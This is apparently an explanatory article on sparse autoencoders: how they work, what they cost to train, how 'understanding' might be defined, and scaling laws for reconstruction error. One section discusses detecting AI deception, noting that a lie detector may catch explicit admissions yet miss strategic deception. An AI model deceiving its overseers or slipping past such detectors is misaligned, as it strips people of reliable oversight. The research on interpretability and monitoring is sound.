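# Measuring whether more interpretability compute yields more understanding

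## How sparse autoencoders work and what they cost to train

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because people can often make sense of the entries, whereas the raw activity is a long row of unlabelled numbers. A larger dictionary takes more compute to train and lets the SAE reproduce the activity more accurately. Whether it also helps people understand the model better is a separate question that is harder to answer.

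### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector for every token, and the numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Most SAE work concerns the residual stream, a running total of the layers' outputs. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token at each of 26 layers.

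Reading those numbers one at a time reveals little, because nothing in the architecture makes any coordinate of the residual stream special, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to match a concept. There is more reason to expect this of neurons, the units inside a layer that pass through an activation function. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic.

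SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction or structure that the model itself uses in this way is called a feature. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can fit only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more at almost right angles. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so the presence of one looks like the faint presence of the others.

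In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed when tiny networks benefit from storing features in overlapping directions, even though those features then interfere with each other. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when each was usually absent.

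*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many dimensions a model needs to store *m* features when at most *k* are active on any input and a linear readout has to recover each one. On the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and the true requirement cannot be much lower. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided few are active at once. Giving the readout a bias and an activation function, as an SAE does, changes little. The theory sets no practical limit on how wide a dictionary might have to be, and it doesn't give the value of *m* for any real model.

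Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Features could be orthogonal to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, or the representation might not be linear. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition. An SAE's design assumes both superposition and linear representation, so doubts about those hypotheses also apply to what the SAE finds.

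### The network and its training objective

Let *x* be the activation vector for one token, with *d* numbers in it. An SAE with *n* dictionary entries computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises, on average over many tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first equation, the encoder, takes the dot product of *x* with *n* learned directions, adds a bias to each result and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU). This gives *n* activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the results to produce the copy $\hat{x}$. In the loss, the squared distance penalises inaccurate copies, while the λ term penalises the sum of the activation strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the λ term,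 a dictionary wider than the activation vector could copy every vector perfectly without separating it into distinct features.

Each dictionary entry, with its direction and activation strength, is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" only for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers use "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because researchers dispute whether latents match features.

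Suppose a toy SAE takes activations of only two numbers and has four latents, each with the same direction in encoder and decoder: city names at (1, 0), past tense at (0, 1), computer code at (−1, 0) and French at (0, −1). The token "Paris" in a French sentence produces the activation (3.0, −1.8). Its dot products with the four directions are 3.0, −1.8, −3.0 and 1.8. An encoder bias of −0.2 lowers each of them, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves city names active at 2.8 and French at 1.6. The decoder returns (2.8, −1.6). The reconstruction term is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and with λ = 0.01 the sparsity term adds 0.044. Four concepts fit into two dimensions here only because those with opposite directions seldom occur together. If a city name appeared inside computer code, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would cancel.

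An SAE's shape is described by its width, *n*, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. On "Paris", the toy has two active latents. A narrower SAE generally needs a higher L0, much as a smaller vocabulary requires longer sentences. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) contains a theorem about this trade-off for exact descriptions and a sufficiently rich set of inputs. It shows that if the true dictionary loses even one word, some situation will take twice as many words to describe. Real SAEs describe activations only approximately, so the theorem is a guide to the trade-off and not a prediction about any trained dictionary.

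In the original design, researchers reach a particular L0 by trying values of λ. The penalty also pushes activations to be too small, which is why 3.0 became 2.8 in the toy example. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is *k* by construction. With *k* = 2 and no bias, the toy SAE copies "Paris" exactly, but with *k* = 1 it loses the French component. Other architectures include JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent; BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together.

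Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the same threshold in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working latents, which shows how badly an SAE's nominal width can overstate the size of its dictionary. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

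### Where the compute goes

Interpretability compute is all the compute people use to understand a model. For an SAE, this means running the language model over text to collect activations, then training the SAE, and then explaining and testing its latents.

The training cost follows from the equations. Encoder and decoder each hold a matrix with *d* × *n* weights. For every token, training involves six multiplications with matrices of that size, two to compute the copy and four to compute the gradients, and each takes about 2*dn* operations. Over *T* tokens this comes to

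$$C_{train} \approx 12\,d\,n\,T .$$

Training the autoencoder takes compute proportional to the activation dimension, the autoencoder's width and the number of tokens. Running the language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters up to the layer under study, regardless of the autoencoder's width.

For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, 32 for each of the 2,304 activation dimensions, and was trained on 500 million tokens. Its two matrices together hold 2 × 2,304 × 73,728 weights, about 340 million. Training it takes 12 × 2,304 × 73,728 × 500 million operations, or about 10¹⁸. Collecting the activations takes about as much compute. They come from layer 12, roughly halfway up a model with 2.6 billion parameters, so collecting them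 takes about 2 × 1.3 billion × 500 million operations, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸. Each SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, and the researchers trained at five sparsity levels for each architecture.

That balance no longer holds for wider SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million latents on the same model, using 16 billion tokens for each. By the formula, training one takes about 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations, more than 450 times as many as training the smaller SAE and about eleven times as many as running the model over the same text.

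Better engineering can lower these figures. Nearly all latents are zero on any token, so Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the zeros. This leaves the encoder's forward pass as the only full-size multiplication and reduces compute by up to a factor of six. Compute still grows in proportion to width, because the encoder has to compute every latent, dead or live, to find out which ones are active.

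Activations collected once can be used to train many SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues saved activations to disk, which took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating it again. Storage is therefore useful when researchers repeatedly retrain on the same data with different settings.

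Explaining latents can take more compute than training them. In the common procedure, a language model reads passages where a latent activates and writes a description, and a language model then uses the description to guess which other passages activate it. The compute required grows with the number of latents. If a model with 70 billion parameters reads and writes 5,000 tokens per latent, explaining the 73,728 latents in the example takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, fifty times as many as training. These assumed figures are only illustrative, but compute on this scale may be why researchers tend to score a sample. Gao and colleagues, for example, computed explanation scores on 400 randomly chosen latents per SAE.

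### The largest public efforts

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 with all the sparsity levels, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. They report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and Google DeepMind (2024) puts the figure at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so the whole suite used tens of thousands of times as much compute as the single SAE in the example above. The stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes.

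Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times the earlier amount, and training over a trillion parameters. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, the same range as before, and L0 targets between 10 and 150. The extra compute went into more models, versions for chat-tuned models, and related dictionaries such as transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. Some of these dictionaries span several layers, and the compute needed for a straightforward implementation grows with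 the square of the number of layers.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. The SAEs have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, almost none of them dead, and an L0 of 50 or 100. Some single dictionaries are much wider than any in these suites. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Developers have used additional compute both to train wider dictionaries for one layer and to train moderately wide ones for every layer of many models, but only the first approach tests the benefit of greater width.

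### Why researchers rely on proxies

The resources used to train a sparse autoencoder are easy to add up, but nobody can total the resulting understanding in the same way, because nobody has a list of the features a language model actually uses. With such a list, one could count how many of them a dictionary recovers and see whether the count rises with width. Elhage and colleagues had to use synthetic features in their experiments because they lacked real ones, and they offered three working definitions of "feature" because they were not confident in any single one. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

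Researchers still have no ground-truth list of features against which to check an SAE. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that would do for SAEs what test loss does for ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues, lacking a gold standard, used the training loss to decide how to spend their compute. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) and McDougall and colleagues (2025) both wrote that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) attribute the habit of optimising sparsity and reconstruction to the same lack of labels. Researchers use these two quantities as proxies for understanding, which they cannot measure.

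## What "more understanding" could mean

People who say that a larger SAE dictionary brings more understanding may mean any of four things. The dictionary may have features for more of the model's concepts (coverage). Researchers may be able to explain what more of the features do (explanation). They may be better at predicting or changing the model's behaviour (prediction and control). Or they may answer a safety question better than someone without the dictionary would (decision value). A larger dictionary could improve one of these without improving the others.

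### Four senses of understanding

Coverage is easy to define but hard to measure, since it requires the list of true features that nobody has. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define a related quantity for toy models whose concepts they choose themselves. If the *n* latents have directions $w_i$ and the true concepts have directions $v_j$, the polysemanticity of the dictionary is

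$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \max_j \cos^2(w_i, v_j)\right).$$

The maximum picks out the concept closest to each latent, so *P* is zero when each latent lines up with a single concept. But a low *P* doesn't guarantee coverage. A dictionary with a thousand copies of one correct latent has *P* = 0 and misses every other concept. Measuring coverage would require checking how well the best latent fits each concept.

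Explanation is more ambiguous, because "what a latent does" can refer to when it activates or to what its activation causes. Templeton and colleagues test separately whether the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, which they call specificity, and whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. A description can pass the specificity test even if the latent has no effect. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against taking a latent's coherent meaning as proof that the model uses it.

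Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply a stricter standard from the philosophy of science. They require a valid mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The label "French text" predicts when a latent will activate but gives no causal chain, so by this standard it is at most part of an explanation.

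To measure prediction, Barez and colleagues propose an experiment in which people guess what the model will do on new inputs, with and without an explanation. The explanation's utility is the difference in accuracy. If people guess correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the explanation, its utility is 15 percentage points. The survey's measures of control are how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers disable a component, how much survives when only that component is working, and how much other behaviours change. Control doesn't require explanation, because people can change a model's behaviour by rewording a prompt without knowing why it works.

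Decision value is the most demanding sense of "more understanding". Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count an insight as actionable when it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability research. They want researchers to compare such insights with ordinary methods like prompting and fine-tuning. They call it "grading on a curve" to compare interpretability methods only with each other. Decision value therefore depends on the alternatives. If someone finds a way to answer the same question with fewer resources, a dictionary loses its decision value even though it hasn't changed.

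### A million latents for grammar or one for deception

Suppose one dictionary has a million well-described latents, all about grammar, and another has a single latent that reliably detects deception. The grammar dictionary is far ahead on coverage and explanation. Which dictionary is better for prediction and control depends on the behaviour, since the first helps with word order and the second with deception. An auditor deciding whether to trust a model's account of its own actions would choose the deception latent and could ignore the million others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

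A latent related to deception may not reliably indicate that a model is deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues found such latents in Claude 3 Sonnet but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that also activates when the model summarises a crime novel would raise many false alarms if used to detect deception.

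Even a reliable latent can flag deception but cannot rule it out. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and is wrongly reassured, because the mechanism is in the other 70%. They add that features with harmless descriptions can still contribute to deceptive behaviour. To decide whether a model is free of something, an auditor therefore needs coverage of whatever could affect the answer. The total number of latents is a poor guide to that coverage. The grammar dictionary wouldn't help, for example, because its million latents all describe the same small part of the model.

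### From compute to safety in four premises

The argument that more compute for SAEs will make AI safer has four premises:

1. More compute lowers the training loss.
2. A lower loss means that the dictionary captures more of the model's features.
3. People can explain the additional features.
4. Those explanations improve safety decisions.

Let *C* be compute, *L* the loss, *F* the number of features captured, *E* the number explained and *V* the value of the resulting decisions. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, the return on a little more compute is

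$$\frac{dV}{dC} = \frac{dV}{dE}\cdot\frac{dE}{dF}\cdot\frac{dF}{dL}\cdot\frac{dL}{dC}.$$

If any factor is zero, so is the product, however large the other three are. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence.

The link from compute to loss has the most direct support, since Templeton and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as a power law with compute when they split that compute well between width and training steps.

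The link from loss to features is weaker. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still provide no insight. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector.

A finite dictionary can also lower its loss in unhelpful ways, such as merging two concepts into one latent. Consistent with the kind of toy case that Mencattini and colleagues analyse, suppose an SAE has two latents for three concepts. Legal language and Latin phrases occur together on 30% of tokens and each occurs alone on 10%, while computer code occurs alone on 40%. Each concept is then present on 40% of tokens. Every missing or wrongly added concept adds 1 to the squared error. If the two latents stand for two separate concepts, the SAE misses the third on 40% of tokens, for an average error of 0.4. If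 one latent stands for code and the other for legal language and Latin together, the SAE errs only when legal language or Latin appears alone, and the average error falls to 0.2. The SAE with the lower error therefore has only one latent that stands for a single concept, instead of two. A third latent would solve the problem in this example, so wider dictionaries may help, but nobody knows how many latents would be enough for a real model.

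Whether people can explain the features depends partly on the networks and partly on the people. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify an unstated conjecture behind the field, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn if those algorithms generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Experience with small networks suggests caution. Barez and colleagues recount how three teams studied the way networks far simpler than a language model learn certain algebraic operations. The first team proposed an explanation, the second argued that it was incomplete and offered a different mechanism, and the third showed that both accounts were incomplete.

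Barez and colleagues call the last premise, that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, "largely untested". Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance on the tasks they are meant to support.

If a premise is false, this argument fails, but SAEs could still be useful. For example, a dictionary might reveal one important surprise while capturing few features overall. A falling loss would then be no reason to expect more surprises from a larger dictionary.

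### The possible curves and what they mean for a funder

Even if all four premises hold, the returns could follow several curves. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the result by the same factor, so a funder can extrapolate from small runs and stop when the next increase costs more than it is worth. If understanding plateaus, the funder should stop near the point where the curve flattens and spend the money on something else. A threshold is harder to plan for because projects below it show nothing, which looks just like a plateau at zero, so the funder has to either pay for a project large enough to cross it or fund none.

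Understanding could also rise and then fall. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an Alignment Forum post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one way this could happen. Researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy end up fitting its quirks. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but miss strategic deception. If understanding behaves like this, a funder should limit dictionary size and watch a measure that nobody is optimising.

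Plotting a proxy for understanding against compute doesn't settle the matter, because the shape of the curve depends on the unit of the vertical axis. The table below uses invented numbers for five SAEs. Suppose an analyst wants to trace a 20-step computation and gets each step wrong with a probability equal to the SAE's reconstruction error. A complete trace is worth $1 million, and a unit of compute costs $100.

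| Compute | Reconstruction error | Explained variance | Error below 6%? | Chance of a complete trace | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | no | 0.004% | −$63 |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | no | 1.2% | $10,500 |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | no | 12% | $112,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | yes | 36% | $258,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | yes | 60% | −$397,000 |

All five curves describe the same SAEs. The error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a power law. Explained variance, which is 100% minus the error, gains 20 points, then 10, then 5, then 2.5, and seems to approach a plateau. Scoring the SAEs as pass or fail at the 6% mark produces a sudden jump. The chance of a complete trace stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly, while the value minus the cost rises and then falls.

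Changing the unit can turn a rising curve into any other rising curve, but not into a falling one. The last column falls only because it also includes the cost. A smooth law for reconstruction error therefore doesn't determine the shape of the curve for understanding. It determines the direction only if understanding depends on the error alone, and the example with Latin and legal language shows how it might not.

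Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models, because some abilities seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute such jumps to the researcher's choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalises the mechanism. If a score $Z_s$ changes smoothly with scale *s* but a benchmark counts only results above a cutoff τ, the benchmark measures the probability that $Z_s > \tau$, which can rise sharply as typical scores pass the cutoff.

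However, some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on two multiple-choice benchmarks even with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models trained to add numbers, differing only in their random seed, still form separate clusters on a continuous measure. A sudden jump in what auditors can do with a dictionary could therefore be real, but researchers would need to see it on more than one metric.

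A funder has a reason to prefer decision value over the other axes. Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate the marginal gain in safety relative to other uses of the same money, which is decision value minus cost. Decision value is also the hardest column to fill in with real numbers.

### What a good proxy needs

Researchers can rarely measure decision value directly, so they have to judge which proxies to trust. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) calls for specifying exactly what any score measures and which decision it supports. It describes the problems that arise when people treat a sound result on one task as proof of something larger. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* suggests checking whether success on the proxy would make researchers believe they had come closer to their real goal. According to the post, it was unclear what a lower but still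 non-zero reconstruction error would show about what SAEs can do.

Above all, a proxy should follow the truth where researchers know it, such as in synthetic data with features they planted. Otherwise, it may measure something other than understanding. For example, *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) warns that some studies of programmers measure how quickly they locate elements of a program, so a better result may mean that they spot structure faster without understanding the program's behaviour any better. For real language models, Mencattini and colleagues check whether a proxy at least moves in the direction their theory requires. This test can provide evidence against a proxy but can't validate one.

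The measurement should also be repeatable. If two SAEs that differ only in their random seed score 0.70 and 0.78, a gain of 0.05 from a wider dictionary could easily be noise. Barez and colleagues recommend varying seeds and training settings and reporting which findings still hold. A proxy also has to separate good dictionaries from bad ones, including deliberately bad ones with random directions, because a proxy that gives everything the same score is perfectly repeatable but worthless.

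Comparing dictionaries of different widths requires care, because the explainable share of latents can fall while the number of explainable latents rises. If people can explain 90% of the latents in a dictionary of 1,000 and 60% in a dictionary of a million, the share has fallen by a third, but the number has grown from 900 to 600,000. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose, and the larger total may include many near-duplicates.

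Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the tendency to keep widening dictionaries without clear justification as a sign of ad hoc explanation. One of their criteria would put a price on width. They look for explanations at a local maximum of

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where *E* now stands for the explanation, Acc(*E*) is the probability it assigns to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. By this criterion, extra latents are worth adding only if they improve accuracy by more than they add to complexity. The answer still depends on how one measures complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as an open question.

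Finally, a proxy should show a gain over a baseline that someone might use, such as prompting the model or training a simple classifier on labelled activations. If auditors with a dictionary find eight of ten hidden flaws, but another team finds the same eight by talking to the model, the audit doesn't show a gain from the dictionary.

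## Reconstruction error and its scaling laws

Reconstruction error is the easiest proxy to measure, because it requires only the activations and the SAE's reconstructions of them. The best-known scaling laws for SAEs describe this error, or a training loss that includes it.

### Normalized error and explained variance

The raw squared error depends on how large a model's activations are, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial copy that ignores the input and always returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

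$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{normalized error}.$$

The normalized error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a trivial copy that always outputs the mean activation. If the average squared distance from the activations to their mean is 50, and from the activations to the SAE's copies is 10, the normalized error is 10/50 = 0.2 and the explained variance is 80%.

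Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers prepare the activations differently. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token of a text has an activation vector more than ten times as long as the others. Its squared length is more than a hundred times as large, so it could dominate an average over raw vectors. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every vector to the same length. They also use passages of only 64 tokens, and they found later tokens harder to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark skip the first 200 tokens of each passage in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). So if explained variance is 75% in one paper and 70% in another, we can't tell from those scores which dictionary is better.

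### Anthropic's loss law

The scaling claim goes back to Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs (the number of latents) and the number of training steps, kept most other settings fixed, and found the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. This loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so with ten times the compute, the best width is a little more than √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large, and the best number of steps grows by a little less than that.

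They used this analysis to decide how long to train the largest of their three SAEs, which has 34 million latents. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on a token, even though most of the largest SAE's latents were dead.

The law describes the training loss, which adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error. A lower loss could come from more accurate copies, smaller activation strengths, or both. The 65% figure is a minimum for all three SAEs, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy the larger ones gained. Templeton and colleagues gave no formula for the curve.

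### OpenAI's law for compute

Gao and colleagues did give a formula. Their TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty, so the main training loss is simply the reconstruction error. For activations taken five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, they found

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where *L* is the normalized error and *C* is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The 0.09 is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term is the reducible error. It equals 0.056 when *C* is 1, meaning that someone spends as much compute on the SAE as OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The exponent determines how quickly the reducible error shrinks.

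The reducible error shrinks slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-0.084} \approx 0.82$, a reduction of about 18%. Halving it takes $2^{1/0.084}$ times the compute, or nearly 4,000 times.

| SAE compute as a fraction of GPT-4's | Reducible error | Total error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.24 | 76% |
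| 10⁻³ | 0.10 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 85% |

The runs behind the fit lie roughly in the range of the first three rows, and the last two rows are extrapolations. The first hundredfold increase in compute adds ten points of explained variance, and the second adds seven. Halving the total error takes much more compute than halving the reducible part, because more compute doesn't lower the error floor. Halving the third row's total error of 0.24 would take roughly 3,000 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, if the formula held that far.

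The formula assumes that researchers stop training each SAE when a wider one would be a better use of the compute. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Since compute is proportional to width times tokens, doubling the width of a fully trained SAE takes about $2^{1.65} \approx 3.1$ times the compute. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break at some point, because otherwise each latent would have almost no data to learn from. They didn't have enough compute to train their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, until its error stopped improving.

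### Width, sparsity and the size of the language model

For fully trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues fitted a joint law in the width *n* and the number of active latents *k*. It has the form

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k), \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The reducible error falls as a power of the width, and faster when more latents can be active at once. Doubling the width removes about 11% of the reducible error at an L0 of 32 and about 14% at an L0 of 128. The irreducible error also drops, from 0.20 to 0.18, between the same two L0 values. The law applies only while L0 is far below the number of dimensions in the activation vector, because copying the vector becomes trivial as L0 approaches that number.

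These floors are about twice the 0.09 in the compute law, although both laws describe GPT-4. Both curves flatten so gradually that the data only weakly determine where they level off. The floor is better read as a sign that progress slows than as a measured property of GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes from the same family as GPT-4, holding L0 at 32. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. Keeping the error constant from one generation of models to the next therefore takes more latents and probably more training tokens. Gao and colleagues fitted the compute law to GPT-4 alone, so it can't predict what the same fraction of compute would achieve on a larger model.

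### What the floor might consist of

A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough SAE could reconstruct any activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore expected SAE reconstruction error to have no floor, but added one to their scaling law because the fits were substantially worse without it. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise.

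When SAEs were trained on random noise vectors with 768 numbers, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations, their error fell with width at an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small itself. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at the GPT-2 exponent and about 34 million times as many at the noise exponent. The error on noise keeps falling as width grows, but it looks almost constant over any range of widths that researchers can train.

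SAE error may not be entirely noise. Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain, which researchers call "dark matter", using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear regression to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation, then tested it on held-out activations. It accounted for about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a predictable share of over 90% in their headline result and 70% to 95% across SAEs.

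Shortened reconstructions do not fully explain this result. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in this case, so a regression could predict some of the error by learning to stretch them. If it had learned only that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space.

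As the SAEs got wider, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models when L0 was held fixed. In other layers it appeared to fall somewhat, although few SAEs were available there. If the middle-layer pattern continues, wider SAEs will keep capturing missing features from the linear part of the error but will not reduce the nonlinear part.

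Further tests suggest that the two parts differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from an SAE where the two were about equal in size. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five points lower on explanation. Both gaps are modest. A more powerful method of choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Both parts, however, damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

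Curved structure may be part of what linear dictionaries miss. If a model represents a quantity along a curved surface, an SAE with a few active latents can only build points in a flat space, so it approximates the surface with flat pieces and leaves error where the surface bends away from them. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) tested this on 150 synthetic surfaces, varying curvature and the number of dimensions independently. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, compared with 23% for the number of dimensions, which mainly determined how quickly the error fell. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The widest SAE had only 4,096 latents, so the experiment can't show whether wider ones would eliminate the remaining error.

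### Scaling fits from 2025 and 2026

Later fits mostly confirm the general shape of OpenAI's curve, but their coefficients differ. For the most detailed fit, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, all with an L0 of 32. They modelled explained variance as a ceiling minus two penalties, one for limited width and one for limited data. The fitted ceiling was 76.0%, and the best SAE reached 72.0%. The width penalty falls with an exponent of 0.486, so doubling the width cuts it by about 29%.

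That seems much faster than the 11% in OpenAI's law at the same L0, but the two agree fairly well about the widths that Koriagin and colleagues tested:

| Increase in width | Points of explained variance gained, Llama-3.1 8B (measured) | Points gained, GPT-4 (from the joint law) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

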